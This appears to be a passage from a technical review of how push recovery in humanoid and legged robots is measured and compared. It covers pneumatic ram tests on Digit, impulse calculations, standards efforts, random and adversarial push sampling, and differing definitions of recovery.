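Their alternative is the linear impactor, a machine that drives a heavy ram along a straight line into a target. Car-safety and sports laboratories use it to strike crash-test dummies and ice-hockey helmets. The one in this study runs on compressed air, and the operator controls it by setting the pressure. The ram's top speed increased linearly with pressure between 1.5 and 4.4 m/s, to within 0.1 m/s.

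Weng and colleagues struck Digit, a humanoid made by Agility Robotics, while it walked in place. The 6.4 kg ram hit the robot from the front, with the centre of the ram's face 99.2 cm above the floor. They fixed a foam block 5.4 cm thick to the robot where they expected the ram to land, because one of its cameras was nearby, and put more foam on the ram. The robot was loosely connected to an overhead rail that kept it from hitting the floor, so they identified falls from the operator's observations and the robot's recorded motion.

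They tested three controllers on the same robot, starting each at about 50 pounds per square inch and raising the pressure to at most 95. They stopped early if the robot fell in two trials in a row, which protected the hardware and meant that the controllers received different numbers of impacts.

| Controller | How it works | Impacts | Results reported individually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based (TM) | Plans steps with a simple rule, then computes joint torques from the robot's equations of motion | 13 | Withstood 26.4 kg·m/s |
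| Partly learned (TL) | A policy plans the motion, and a model-based layer carries it out | 9 | Recovered at 3.214 m/s, fell at 3.216 m/s |
| Manufacturer's (AR) | An earlier version of Digit's default controller, with undisclosed internals | 14 | Fell at 3.89 m/s, recovered at 4.23 m/s |

The speeds are the ram's, and multiplying them by its mass gives its momentum in kg·m/s, which is equivalent to newton-seconds. Weng and colleagues call the model-based controller the most effective of the three. They compare the 26.4 kg·m/s it withstood with an average of 26.5 reported for straight punches by Olympic boxers, as a way to think about how much robustness is enough. They note that details such as the surface materials are not comparable.

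The manufacturer's controller, however, recovered from a ram moving at 4.23 m/s, a momentum of 27.1 kg·m/s. That is slightly more than the top-ranked controller's figure, so the ranking must rest on more than the largest impact withstood. The headline number is best read as a good result from the controller with the best overall record, not as the largest impact Digit withstood.

It was also hard to treat the three controllers equally. The manufacturer's controller stops stepping when the commanded speed is zero, so an operator had to keep the robot walking by constantly sending tiny speed commands. The operator could also keep the robot near its mark. With the other two controllers, the robot marched in place on its own and drifted.

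The ram reaches its top speed just before contact, so the robot's drift changes the time between top speed and impact. The gap averaged 0.018 seconds for the manufacturer's controller and 0.072 seconds for the model-based one. At 4 m/s, a ram covers about 7 cm in the shorter time and 29 cm in the longer one. Weng and colleagues attribute the difference to how well each controller holds its position, although the operator's help probably accounts for some of it. Because the gap varies, they describe each test by the ram's speed at impact rather than its top speed.

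The controllers also hold the torso at different heights, while the ram stayed at 99.2 cm, so it struck a slightly different part of the body under each controller. Poddar and colleagues found in simulation that push height affects recovery, so a comparison between controllers should record where the ram hits the body as well as the ram's height.

### Why momentum and not force

Most simulation studies describe a push by its force. Weng and colleagues argue that this is unfair in hardware tests, because the force of an impact depends on how long it lasts, which depends partly on the robot. A ram with 26.4 kg·m/s of momentum exerts an average force of 1,320 N if it stops in 0.02 seconds, but 660 N if it stops in 0.04 seconds.

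In their recordings, the ram slowed down faster against the manufacturer's controller than against the model-based one, especially at high speeds. A table of forces would therefore make the impacts on the manufacturer's controller look harder, even with the ram at the same setting. The ram's momentum just before contact does not have this problem because the robot has not yet affected it.

The pendulum model gives a physical reason to agree, since two impacts this short move the capture point about the same distance if they have equal impulse. The force still affects whether something breaks and whether a camera needs a foam block in front of it.

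But the ram's incoming momentum is not the same as the impulse that the robot receives. The impulse equals the change in the ram's momentum:

J = M(v − v′)

Here M is the ram's mass, v is its speed before impact and v′ is its speed after, which is negative if it bounces back. The robot receives all of the ram's incoming momentum if the ram stops dead, and more if it bounces. Weng and colleagues report that the ram's speed decayed to zero and that the ram sometimes bounced back. A ram that arrives at 4.12 m/s and bounces back at 0.5 m/s delivers 29.6 N·s, 12% more than its incoming momentum of 26.4 N·s.

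A rough estimate of the range treats the robot as a loose block of mass m, which is reasonable for an impact of a few hundredths of a second. The impulse is then

J = (1 + e) · v · Mm/(M + m)

where e is the bounciness of the contact, that is, the speed at which the two bodies separate divided by the speed at which they met. With a 6.4 kg ram and a 35 kg robot, a contact with no bounce (e = 0) delivers 85% of the ram's incoming momentum, because the ram keeps moving forward with the robot. At e = 0.5 it delivers 127%. The two quantities agree only when e equals M/m, about 0.18 here. A real robot also bends at the hips and knees, so the ram at first meets less than its full mass.

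The padding and the stiffness of the controlled joints both affect e. The same robot can therefore receive different impulses from identical rams when it runs different controllers, and the impulse is probably larger when the joints are stiffer. Whether this is unfair depends on the purpose of the test. If a warehouse operator wants to know whether a robot can withstand a collision with a trolley, the relevant quantities are the trolley's mass and speed, and any extra impulse from the trolley bouncing off is part of the test. An engineer who wants to compare the test with a simulation, or with the capture point, needs the impulse that reached the robot.

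A test report can give both figures because the linear impactor already records the ram's speed during contact. The delivered impulse is the ram's mass times the change in that speed, provided the impactor's guide and air cylinder do not absorb much of it.

### The same impact with different outcomes

With the partly learned controller, Weng and colleagues' robot recovered from the ram at 3.214 m/s and fell at 3.216 m/s, a difference in momentum of 0.0128 kg·m/s. The ram's speed is repeatable only to within 0.1 m/s, or 0.64 kg·m/s, which is fifty times that difference. The two impacts were therefore the same in practice, though the robot fell after only one of them.

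With the manufacturer's controller, the robot fell when the ram was moving at 3.89 m/s but recovered when it was moving at 4.23 m/s. The difference is more than three times the ram's error, so the robot recovered from a harder impact than the one that made it fall. Weng and colleagues say that only simulation studies had identified this pattern before.

They attribute it to the complex feedback in the robot's controller and do not investigate further. The stride is a likely cause. The gap between the capture point and the support grows exponentially, so a foot that lands 0.1 seconds later has to cover a gap about 45% larger. A robot about to put its foot down can therefore recover much more easily than one that has just lifted it. For each impact they recorded which foot was on the ground and whether the other was rising or coming down, but they did not control this timing. Li and colleagues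 also attributed the uneven sideways thresholds of their simulated G1 to the stride.

The robot's drift and torso sway could also contribute. Weng and colleagues describe both as minor in their tests but say that their effect on the outcome is unclear.

A tester could fire the ram at a chosen moment in the stride. Weng and colleagues reject this as unfair because they count the phase of the stride among the robot's own uncertainties, which a test should leave free to vary. Leaving it free makes the outcome of each impact partly a matter of chance. If a robot recovers from a given impact 60% of the time, a single trial will be misleading whether the robot recovers or falls. Li and colleagues fixed the moment of the push and got a clean threshold in each direction, though only for that moment. Both approaches are defensible if the report says which one the testers used and, where the timing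 varies, if they repeat each push often enough to estimate the recovery rate.

Thirty-six impacts spread over three controllers and a range of speeds are too few for this. The stopping rule also adds some noise. If a robot falls independently with probability p in each trial, the expected number of trials to reach two falls in a row is (1 + p)/p², which is 6 if the robot falls half the time and 30 if it falls a fifth of the time. From its nine impacts alone, we can't tell whether the partly learned controller was weaker than the others or had an unlucky pair of trials. Weng and colleagues call the study preliminary and list more tests and a more rigorous statistical analysis as future work.

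### Booster Lab's swinging weight

Few laboratories own a pneumatic ram, but most can drop or swing a weight. In *Booster Lab*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a walking and running policy for the Booster T1 humanoid, with velocity pushes among the training disturbances. They then tested the policy on the real robot using a 10 kg ball released from 1.3 m. They estimate that the ball transferred an impulse of "up to approximately 50 Ns" to the robot, and they show it recovering without a fall.

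A ball that falls 1.3 m reaches a speed of √(2gh) = √(2 × 9.81 × 1.3), or 5.05 m/s, whether it drops freely or swings on a rope. Its momentum is then 50.5 kg·m/s. The estimate is the ball's whole momentum, so it equals the impulse on the robot only if the ball stops completely on impact.

By the same formula as for the ram, a 10 kg ball that hits a 35 kg robot at that speed delivers about 39 N·s if it does not bounce and about 59 N·s if e is 0.5. So 50 N·s is a plausible middle value, but a bouncy ball could deliver more.

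The release height is a larger source of doubt. The calculation assumes that the ball was released 1.3 m above the point of impact. If it was released 1.3 m above the floor and struck the robot at, for example, 0.7 m, the drop was only 0.6 m, the speed 3.4 m/s and the momentum 34 kg·m/s. Chen and colleagues do not say which height they mean. They also do not report the number of impacts, their direction or the point of contact, so the test shows that the policy can recover from a substantial blow but does not establish a push threshold.

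It does show that gravity is less of a limit than Weng and colleagues suggest, at least for a robot that stays in one place. Even on the lower reading, the ball carried more momentum than the largest individual figure reported from the ram tests, because its mass made up for its low speed. A swinging ball would be a respectable instrument if testers reported the drop height, the mass and the point of contact, and provided a video of the rebound. A pendulum is poorly suited to hitting a robot that is walking across the room.

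### Inferring the push from the robot's own motion

Some teams estimate the push from how far the robot moved. In *Reactive Humanoid Multi-Contact Using Learned Stability Models*, McCrory, Park and colleagues (2026) built a planner that lets the humanoid Alex catch itself by putting a hand on a nearby wall or tilted surface. They pushed the real robot 32 times, 20 while it stood and 12 while it walked beside a wall.

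They write that the size of these pushes "cannot be directly measured", so they instead use the slope of the capture point error, meaning how quickly the robot's capture point moves away from where the controller had planned it to be at the time of the push. The average slope differed by less than 5% between trials with their planner and the comparison trials. They take this as evidence that the two sets of pushes were about equally hard.

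In the pendulum model, while a force F acts on the robot, it adds F/(mω) to the capture point's speed, where ω is again the pendulum's natural frequency. Such a slope therefore tracks the force, not its duration.

McCrory and colleagues model the bump of a hand landing on a wall as an impulse of 4 N·s and say that this moves Alex's capture point 1.6 cm, which makes mω about 250 kg/s. A 100 N push then drives the capture point away at an initial speed of 0.4 m/s, whether it lasts 0.1 seconds and delivers 10 N·s or lasts 0.2 seconds and delivers 20 N·s. The total distance the capture point moves, about 4 cm for the shorter push and 8 cm for the longer one, would distinguish the two better than the initial speed.

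The proxy also depends on the controller, which is another weakness. A controller that quickly shifts the robot's centre of pressure slows the capture point, so the same push produces a smaller slope. If two balance controllers were compared, the pushes on the better one could therefore look milder. This is less of a problem in McCrory and colleagues' standing tests, because both sets of trials used the same controller and differed only in where the hand went. For a standing robot, the planner did not act until the error reached 3 cm, so the start of each push was nearly the same. By the conversion above, 3 cm corresponds to a sudden push of about 7.5 N·s.

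The walking trials are harder to interpret because the comparison group consisted of the pushes that did not trigger the planner. When the robot is walking, the planner triggers at an error of 4.5 cm, so some of those pushes may have been weaker. The robot recovered in 316 milliseconds on average with its hand on the wall and 384 milliseconds without, a reduction of 18%. If the pushes in the comparison group were weaker, the planner's real advantage is larger than that. The similar slopes are some evidence that they were not weaker, with the limits just described.

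In the same paper's simulations, McCrory and colleagues applied an impulse to the robot's pelvis and searched for the largest one it could withstand. A standing robot pushed forward withstood 15.6 N·s without using its hands, 25.8 N·s if it grabbed the nearest surface and 29.4 N·s with the new planner. For the hardware tests they report times but no impulses, so readers can't tell whether the real pushes were close to these limits. They say they plan to use higher push forces next.

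A pusher that records its own force, like the one McGreavy and colleagues used on people, would fill this gap. The tester would not need to make every push the same, because the results could be plotted as recovery against impulse. Variation between pushes would then be useful because it would cover a wider range of impulses.

| Study | Robot | How they pushed it | What they know about the size |
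|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues | Digit | 6.4 kg ram, from the front | Ram's speed before and during contact |
| Chen and colleagues | Booster T1 | 10 kg ball released from 1.3 m | Mass and height; an estimate of up to about 50 N·s |
| McCrory and colleagues | Alex | 32 pushes, standing and walking | Slope of the capture point error |
| Fu and colleagues | Tiangong 3.0 | 68 kicks | Not measured |
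| Poddar and colleagues | H1-2 | Pushes by hand | Not measured |

### Standards

Weng has also tried to turn the ram test into a standard. In June 2023, as technical contact, he registered proposal WK86916, *New Test Methods for Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robots* (ASTM, 2023), with ASTM International, which publishes test methods for industry. The stated reason was that no standard existed in the area. In an announcement the following month, ASTM (2023) quoted him as saying that the goal was to evaluate whether a legged robot can walk without falling over, so that robots are safe enough to work around people.

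Progress has been slow. In September 2025, ASTM's page for its legged robot subcommittee, F45.06, listed only this proposal and no published standards. In February 2026, more than two and a half years after the proposal opened, its ballot and status fields were still blank.

Norton, who chairs ASTM's robotics committee, gives some idea of what the test method might contain in his talk *Robotics Standards and Performance Measurement* (2025). His slides move from "The Kick Test" and "The Hockey Stick Test" to the linear-impactor study. He lists that study under WK86916 along with one of a humanoid walking on a moving surface, so the final method may cover disturbances other than a blow to the torso.

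Norton's slides also report that a 1998 ISO procedure for measuring how precisely an industrial robot arm returns to the same position does not give consistent results on humanoids. One of the robots tested was a Unitree G1. A precise ram is therefore not enough to make a push test repeatable, as the fall at 3.216 m/s already suggests.

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, moved faster and in July 2026 published ISO 18646-5, an 18-page standard on the locomotion of legged service robots. According to ISO (2026), the standard describes methods for specifying and evaluating how well such robots move, and is not intended for verifying or validating safety requirements. A manufacturer therefore can't use it to claim that its robot is safe to stand next to. ISO explained that the final draft covered robots with two, four or more legs and left users to choose which aspects of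 performance to test for a given type of robot. The published scope does not list the individual tests or mention pushes.

A separate ISO project, ISO 25785-1, covers safety. It applies to industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, including humanoids, four-legged robots and two-wheeled balancing robots. It is limited to workplaces where public access is restricted or prohibited, so it excludes home robots. Its scope covers all significant hazards in normal use and foreseeable misuse, which would seem to include a person bumping into the robot, but the scope does not mention a push test.

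According to ISO, the project was a committee draft open for comment in June 2026. Work on a European version began in January 2026, according to *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*, a project page from DIN, the German standards body. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the ISO working group, reports in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that development began in July 2025 and follows a three-year timeline, which would put publication in mid-2028.

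## Choosing which pushes to test

A laboratory that can deliver a push of known size still has to choose which pushes to test. At least six properties affect the outcome: the push's size, direction and duration, where it lands on the body, the moment in the stride, and the motion the robot is trying to perform. Ten sizes, eight directions, three durations, three heights, five moments in the stride and four walking speeds make 14,400 combinations. At a minute each, one trial of every combination would take a real robot 240 hours. A simulator that runs 4,096 robots at once could finish in four batches. But a second push can arrive while the robot is still recovering from the first, and there are about 207 million ordered pairs, so testing every sequence is impractical even in simulation.

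The properties also interact. In *On Safety Testing, Validation, and Characterization with Scenario-Sampling*, Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2022) applied a fixed push every two seconds to a simulated robot. It survived at least 100 trials when walking backwards at 0.2 m/s, stepping on the spot, or walking forwards at 0.4 m/s, but fell in two of five trials when walking forwards at 0.2 m/s.

They also found that Cassie, the two-legged robot, resisted pushes from the left better at 0.2 m/s and pushes from the right better at 0.4 m/s. Its controller made it drift left at the lower speed and right at the higher one, by less than 5 cm in 10 seconds, and that seems to have been enough to change which side was weaker.

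Testing pushes from only one direction is not enough, because robots differ in which direction they handle worst. The four-legged robot in *Variable Stiffness for Robust Locomotion through Reinforcement Learning* had the most trouble with pushes from the side. Bolt, a two-legged robot with points for feet, handled side pushes well but front pushes less well, according to *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025).

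### Fixed grids

A fixed grid is a list of pushes chosen in advance and applied to every controller. *ADP* (2026), a study of humanoid walking, uses velocity pushes in four directions, from 1.5 to 4.5 m/s in steps of 0.5 m/s, for a total of 28 conditions. A grid can also vary when in the stride the push occurs. *Enhancing Model-Based Step Adaptation for Push Recovery through Reinforcement Learning* (2024) maps the largest recoverable push in every direction for four parts of the walking cycle, two with both feet on the ground and two with only one foot on the ground.

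Another laboratory can repeat a grid exactly, and every controller faces the same pushes. But the results don't show what happens between the grid points. For the 35 kg humanoid from the earlier example, a grid spacing of 0.5 m/s corresponds to an impulse of 17.5 N·s, more than the robot can absorb without stepping. Two controllers whose limits differ by less than that can get identical results.

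Many testers raise the force until the robot falls, as *HAFO* does in its eight directions. This assumes that a robot that falls at one force also falls at every larger one. Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2022) found a counterexample in *On the Comparability and Optimal Aggressiveness of the Adversarial Scenario-based Safety Testing*. While slowing down at a walking speed of 0.2 m/s, a simulated Cassie with a learned controller fell under a sideways force of 10 N but stayed up under 20 N. A tester raising the force would have stopped at 10 N, and one who started at 20 N might have declared the robot safe. The ram tests on a real Digit gave a similar result.

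### Random sampling

In random sampling, the tester sets a range for each property and draws pushes from those ranges. The share of trials that end in a fall estimates the average failure rate over those ranges. If the true failure rate is 10%, the estimate is typically within about 6 percentage points with 100 trials and about 2 with 1,000.

An average fall rate depends on the range of pushes tested. *Predictive Style Matching* (2026) reports average fall rates of 4.1% and 4.4% for two humanoid controllers and 21.5% for a third over a suite of disturbances. A suite with more hard pushes could widen the small gap between the first two or reverse it. Random pushes can also leave some regions thinly covered. The Bolt study divided more than 300 pushes into 45° sectors by direction, an average of fewer than 40 per sector. The robot looked unusually robust in one sector, which the study attributes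 to too few data points.

Weng and colleagues use random sampling to find out where a robot is safe as well as how often it falls. Their method starts with a set of conditions, such as walking speeds combined with push forces, that might be safe:

1. Draw a condition from the set at random and run the robot for up to 10 seconds.
2. If the robot falls, remove that condition and any others known to lead to it, and test more heavily nearby.
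3. If the robot stays up but reaches a state outside the set, add that state.
4. Stop after N runs in a row without a fall or a change to the set.

The number N follows from a short calculation. If more than a fraction ε of the conditions led to a fall, the chance of N clean runs in a row would be less than (1 − ε)^N. Setting this equal to a small number β gives

N = ln β / ln(1 − ε)

With ε = 0.02 and β = 0.001, N is 342, and the tester can say with 99.9% confidence that at most one condition in fifty leads to a fall. In three tests of speed changes and slopes with the simulated Digit, the whole procedure took 619 runs on average, which is less than two hours of robot time. The set grows exponentially with the number of properties it includes.

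The guarantee holds only for pushes drawn from the same distribution as the test pushes. It bounds how often failures occur, but not how bad the worst case is.

### A trained attacker, step by step

An adversarial search looks for the pushes that make a robot fall under a particular controller. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train a second neural network, the attacker, to topple a simulated ANYmal. Their first target was a walking policy trained with the published code of Rudin and colleagues. The robot walked on flat ground at 0.4 m/s.

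The attacker receives the same 48 numbers as the walking policy: the speed command, the direction of gravity, the body's velocity and rotation, the joint angles and speeds, and the previous joint targets.

At every control step, it applies a horizontal force to the robot's body, in any direction. In their first experiment, Shi and colleagues allowed sideways forces to one side only.

The attacker can apply at most 100 N along each axis. On a 50 kg robot, 100 N for one 0.02-second step changes the speed by only 0.04 m/s. But the total impulse has no cap, so the attacker can push continuously.

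The attacker's reward drops by one point for every step in which the robot has not failed, so the attacker does best by causing a failure quickly. It also receives smaller rewards for tilting the robot's body, making it rock quickly, and driving joint torques above their limits, which guide the search before any fall occurs. A separate penalty on the network's weights limits how sharply its output can change when its input changes. Without the penalty, the attacker flipped between maximum force in opposite directions, which Shi and colleagues considered unrealistic.

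Four standard tests used the same force limit as the attacker: a constant random force, random forces every two seconds, maximum forces in random directions every two seconds, and a single impact lasting 0.2 seconds. None of these caused a fall in 1,000 trials, while the attacker toppled the robot every time. Some of the standard tests also pushed hard or for a long time, so the attacker's advantage probably came from matching its pushes to the robot's motion.

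Both results can be correct. Zero falls in 1,000 trials means, with 95% confidence, that the random test topples the robot less than about 0.3% of the time. It is also more than the 917 runs without a fall that the formula requires for ε = 0.01 and β = 0.0001. A controller can therefore have a very low average failure rate under random pushes even if an attacker that reads the robot's sensors can topple it easily.

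People found the weakness hard to exploit. Shi and colleagues invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to topple the simulated robot with joysticks, which also let them change some of its speed commands. Each had five minutes after learning the controls, and three of them succeeded. Their attacks took 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds on average, compared with 1.38 seconds for an attacker that was limited to five updates a second and had no access to the joint readings.

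### A harder target, and a test on the real robot

Shi and colleagues then attacked a stronger ANYmal policy, which was part of the winning entry in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition for robots in underground environments. The attacker could change the speed commands by up to 0.5 m/s, add errors of up to 3° to the robot's orientation estimate, and apply up to 15 N to its feet. No single type of attack toppled the robot within these limits, but every combination of two or three did. A test that only pushes the robot can therefore miss failures that require both a push and a sensor error.

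The tests on the real robot used only commands and orientation errors, because the simulated forces could not be reproduced accurately. As in simulation, the robot lost its balance when the errors reached 3° and stayed up when they were limited to 2°. An early stop kept it from hitting the ground.

They also retrained the policy, replacing the usual random disturbances with the attacker 5% of the time. New attackers then failed to topple it, even with orientation errors of up to 5°, and its average speed-tracking error changed by less than 0.01 m/s on each of four terrains.

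A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, since the attacker's training may have missed a weakness. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not guaranteed to find every weakness, and that each training run tends to settle on one strategy. When they rewarded the attacker only for lowering the walking policy's reward, it made the robot walk badly but never toppled it. A tester who used only that reward would have concluded that the robot was robust. Because a better attacker might need less force, the smallest force that an attacker needs is only an upper limit on the smallest force that can topple the robot.

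### Later attackers

Several 2025 studies train attackers against walking robots. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025) rewards its attacker with the negative of the walking policy's reward, to avoid hand-tuning. The same reward failed to cause falls for Shi and colleagues. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests attacks on ANYmal and Aliengo, another four-legged robot. Both papers limit episodes to four seconds, which would have been too short for two of the three successful volunteers.

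Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, limit how often the attacker acts by letting it decide at each step whether to attack and giving it a fixed penalty each time it does. They argue that constant attacks spread effort over moments when the robot is stable and teach the controller to be overcautious. Their attacker alters sensor readings and joint commands on the G1 and applies no pushes, but a similar limit would suit a push test, because an attacker allowed only three pushes, for example, has to find the moments when the robot is most vulnerable.

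In *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (2025), a two-legged robot under constant forces on its torso stayed up for an average of 9.71 seconds when trained against an attacker and 8.48 seconds when trained without one. Modelling the closed linkages in the robot's legs during training made a larger difference, since a policy trained without that modelling lasted 4.77 seconds.

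### When a harsher test misranks controllers

Weng and colleagues prove that adversarial tests, which are meant to find failures in fewer trials, cannot do so for every robot. If all conceivable robots are equally likely, every order of trying the same set of pushes finds failures equally quickly on average. For example, with only two pushes, A and B, trying A first saves a trial on a robot that falls only under A but wastes one on a robot that falls only under B.

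Real robots are not equally likely to behave in every conceivable way, and Weng and colleagues accept that a tester who knows something about the robot can do better than chance. The theorem is still a useful warning that a search order that works well on one controller may work badly on another. Of their two Cassie controllers, one was especially weak against pushes from the rear left at low speed, while the other was weak in a different quadrant. Concentrating tests on either region would make one controller look worse than the other mainly because of the choice of pushes.

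Weng and colleagues propose a strict definition for comparing tests that use different pushes. One test is more aggressive than another if the robot survives the second test in every condition where it survives the first, and the reverse is not true. A test with a higher failure rate is not necessarily more aggressive in this sense, so passing it does not guarantee passing the other test. In their simulated driving tests, a learned attacker caused collisions in 40.7% of runs against one driving program, compared with 16.4% for a simpler scripted attacker. Yet in about 7% of starting conditions, the program was safe against the learned attacker and unsafe against the scripted one. In one case, the learned attacker cut in too early, which gave the car time to brake.

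A harsher test can separate two controllers that both pass a milder one. *HANDOFF* (2026) describes humanoid policies that all stayed upright under pushes four times as large as those in training. The policies with extra stability rewards showed an advantage only when the pushes reached six times the training size.

A harsher test can also reverse a ranking, as happened in the *Variable Stiffness* study beyond its training range of 50 to 150 N. The test pushes lasted 0.1 seconds and ranged from 50 to 300 N. The controllers differ in how they set the stiffness of the joints:

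| Controller | Recovered, pushes under 150 N | Recovered, pushes under 300 N |
|---|---|---|
| Separate stiffness for every joint | 98.7% | 90.4% |
| One stiffness per joint type | 100.0% | 81.6% |
| One stiffness per leg | 99.7% | 85.7% |
| Fixed high stiffness | 99.8% | 81.8% |

The best and worst of the six controllers in the study swapped places. The right-hand column includes the milder pushes, so it understates the difference between them on hard pushes. If the test pushes were evenly spread between 50 and 300 N, the controller with separate stiffness recovered from about 85% of pushes above 150 N, and the one with stiffness by joint type from about 69%. Which controller is better depends on where the robot will work, because the one with stiffness by joint type still has the better average if fewer than about 8% of the pushes there exceed 150 N.

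Attackers also make controllers harder to compare. An attacker trained against controller A and then used on controller B is likely to make B look more robust than it is. Training a new attacker for each controller, as Shi and colleagues did, avoids this, but then a controller can look robust because its attacker was poorly trained. Training several attackers per controller, each from a different random start, would reduce that risk.

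### Pushes held out from training

Testers often draw their pushes from the same distribution as the training pushes. This checks whether training worked and estimates real performance if the robot will meet similar pushes, but it gives little evidence about anything else. For example, Carroll and colleagues' near-perfect success rates came from test pushes with the same timing as those in the recordings.

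A held-out push differs from all training pushes in some property that the tester chose in advance, usually size. *ADAPT* (2026) trains with torso forces up to 40 N and tests with up to 60 N, and both *HANDOFF* and the *Variable Stiffness* study go further beyond their training ranges. But a larger push of the same kind, in the same simulator, leaves most other properties unchanged.

A test can also use push directions left out of training. Shi and colleagues trained a policy with forces only within 45° of the forward and backward directions, and as expected, it was weak against sideways pushes. An attacker found the weakness to the left. After retraining against that attacker, the policy was still weak to the right until it was retrained against a second one.

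Testers can also hold out the order of pushes. In another experiment, Shi and colleagues trained a policy with random forces of up to 100 N that changed five times a second. The policy survived larger forces than one trained without random pushes, but an attacker with the same 100 N limit still toppled it, using sequences that random training was unlikely to produce.

Testers can also usefully hold out the contact point or the duration, or apply a force instead of a velocity push. A push is no longer held out once developers use its results to adjust the controller. Likewise, an attacker used for retraining is no longer a fair test, so Shi and colleagues trained new ones afterwards.

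### Whether adversarial pushes are realistic

One objection to adversarial pushes is that nobody who bumps into a robot reads its joint sensors and adjusts the push 50 times a second. If random pushes never topple the robot in 1,000 trials, a fall caused by an adversary may be too rare to be worth fixing.

Shi and colleagues reply that they used field experience to limit the size of each disturbance and, for the stronger policy, how quickly it could change, with at least 0.2 seconds to go from zero to the maximum. They also measured the real robot's orientation errors on flat indoor ground and found peaks of almost 3°, about the size that toppled it. They expect larger errors on rough or slippery ground, and conclude that the risk of such failures in operation is "non-negligible".

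The measurement shows that errors of that size occur, but not how often they occur in the harmful order and together with the harmful commands. The reply is even weaker for pushes, since the 100 N attacks took place only in simulation. The volunteers' results also partly support the objection, because 97 out of 100 people failed to topple the robot when trying to.

An attack can be useful even if it is unlikely to happen in practice. Retraining against the attacker barely reduced walking accuracy, and the retrained robot kept its balance better on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress. But estimating how often a robot will fall in a warehouse requires sampling pushes like those that occur there. Weng and colleagues suggest this approach for a humanoid that walks among pedestrians, where the test would imitate how the crowd moves.

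## Deciding whether the robot recovered, and scoring it

A robot has arguably recovered from a push if it stays on its feet but wanders off course, or if it drops to a knee and gets up again. Studies treat these cases differently, so a success rate means little unless the reader knows how the study defined recovery.

### What counts as recovery

Many studies count a recovery whenever the robot does not fall, but they define a fall in different ways. Li and colleagues counted any ground contact by a part other than a foot as a fall. *iGPC* (2026), a study of humanoids that can grab a rail, counts a fall when a knee, the pelvis, the torso or the head presses on the ground with more than 10 N for three control steps in a row, so the robot may put a hand down. *ADP* also allows kneeling, because it counts a fall only when the torso makes contact, the robot's base (roughly the pelvis) drops below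 0.30 m, or the robot tilts by more than about 53°.

These rules only require the robot to stay up. *RecoverFormer* (Liu, 2026) also requires a simulated G1 to return to stable standing within 10 seconds while keeping its tilt within 45°, though Liu does not say how still the robot has to be.

In *P-BFM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) test whether the robot gets back to what it was doing. Their G1 policy follows recorded human motions, such as walking, dancing and jumping, over stairs and slopes. Within 3 or 5 seconds of the push, depending on the version of the score, the robot's heading must be within 30° of the recording and its horizontal velocity within 0.5 m/s. It must then stay within both limits until the 10-second run ends, but it does not have to return to its original path.

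A walking G1 that is shoved from behind might land on one knee, get up within four seconds and walk on at the right speed, but 40° to the left of its course. Li and colleagues and *iGPC* would record a fall. *ADP* would record a success if the torso stayed clear of the ground, and Liu would record one if the robot ended up standing steadily. Wang and colleagues would ignore the knee but fail the robot for its heading. If the heading were right, the robot would pass the 5-second version of their criterion and fail the 3-second version.

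Wang and colleagues warn that their score is not a rate of recovery from falls, because it does not include whether the robot is upright. In a motion with little travel, a robot that fell onto its side and lay facing the right way would meet both conditions.

This kind of rule also depends on how well the controller follows the motion when the robot isn't pushed. Wang and colleagues checked the last second before each push. In one set of tests, a comparison controller called PMT was already outside the limits in 98.98% of trials, compared with 20.30% for the team's own policy. PMT's recovery rate was 1.07% and the team's was 69.50%, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that most of PMT's failures have little to do with the push. A control run without a push would show how much of the difference the push caused.

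Some "recovery rates" measure how often a robot gets up from the floor. Poddar and colleagues report a 93.4% recovery rate from random starting poses and falls. *ROOF* (2026), which trains a humanoid to get up from under an obstacle, turns off pushes during its tests. Its robot has 20 seconds to stand up and must then stay standing for 3 seconds, with its head at least 1.15 m high and more than 20 N of force on each foot.

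### Four scores for the same pushes

*ADP* illustrates the usual scores well because it reports four of them for the same simulated G1. Its new method, ADP, adds a reward for moving with forces and momentum like those in a set of planned reference motions. The strongest baseline, AMP, rewards similarity to the same motions in joint positions and speeds. Of the other two controllers, one matches the forces and momentum directly, without a discriminator, and the other is trained on task rewards alone. The test push changes the body's velocity by 3.0 m/s in one of four directions, an impulse of 99 N·s.

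| Method | Success rate | Push threshold | Recovery time | Velocity error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task rewards only | 5.5% | 49.5 N·s | 10.52 s | 2.89 m/s |
| Direct matching | 14.1% | 66.0 N·s | 9.73 s | 2.68 m/s |
| AMP | 73.4% | 99.0 N·s | 4.76 s | 1.30 m/s |
| ADP | 91.4% | 115.5 N·s | 2.48 s | 0.84 m/s |

The success rate is the share of trials without a fall. The push threshold is the largest impulse at which the success rate, averaged over the four directions, stays above 80%. Recovery time is how long the errors in velocity and tilt take to drop below fixed limits. Velocity error is the root-mean-square difference between the commanded and actual horizontal velocity after the push.

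The last two scores measure differences that the success rate misses. In a sideways push that the paper plots, both robots stayed up. The AMP robot regained its speed, but its torso rocked by 10 to 15° for almost two seconds, while the ADP robot settled in 1 to 1.5 seconds.

Velocity error depends on how long the tester measures. The push sets the initial error at 3 m/s, whatever the controller does. If the robot is back on speed by the end of the measurement window, doubling the window lowers the score by 29% for the same recovery.

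An impulse of 99 N·s is far more than the 38 N·s that the pendulum robot in the earlier example could absorb with any number of steps. That robot could take a 0.4 m step every 0.3 seconds, a speed of 1.3 m/s. The AMP and ADP policies learned partly from reference motions that include running, so they may have withstood forward pushes by running, but that does not explain how they withstood sideways ones.

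Averaging over directions can hide a weakness. A robot that always survives pushes from three directions and survives the fourth 25% of the time averages 81%, which meets the 80% threshold. Such gaps between directions are realistic, since Li and colleagues' G1 had a weak side.

### A gain of one step

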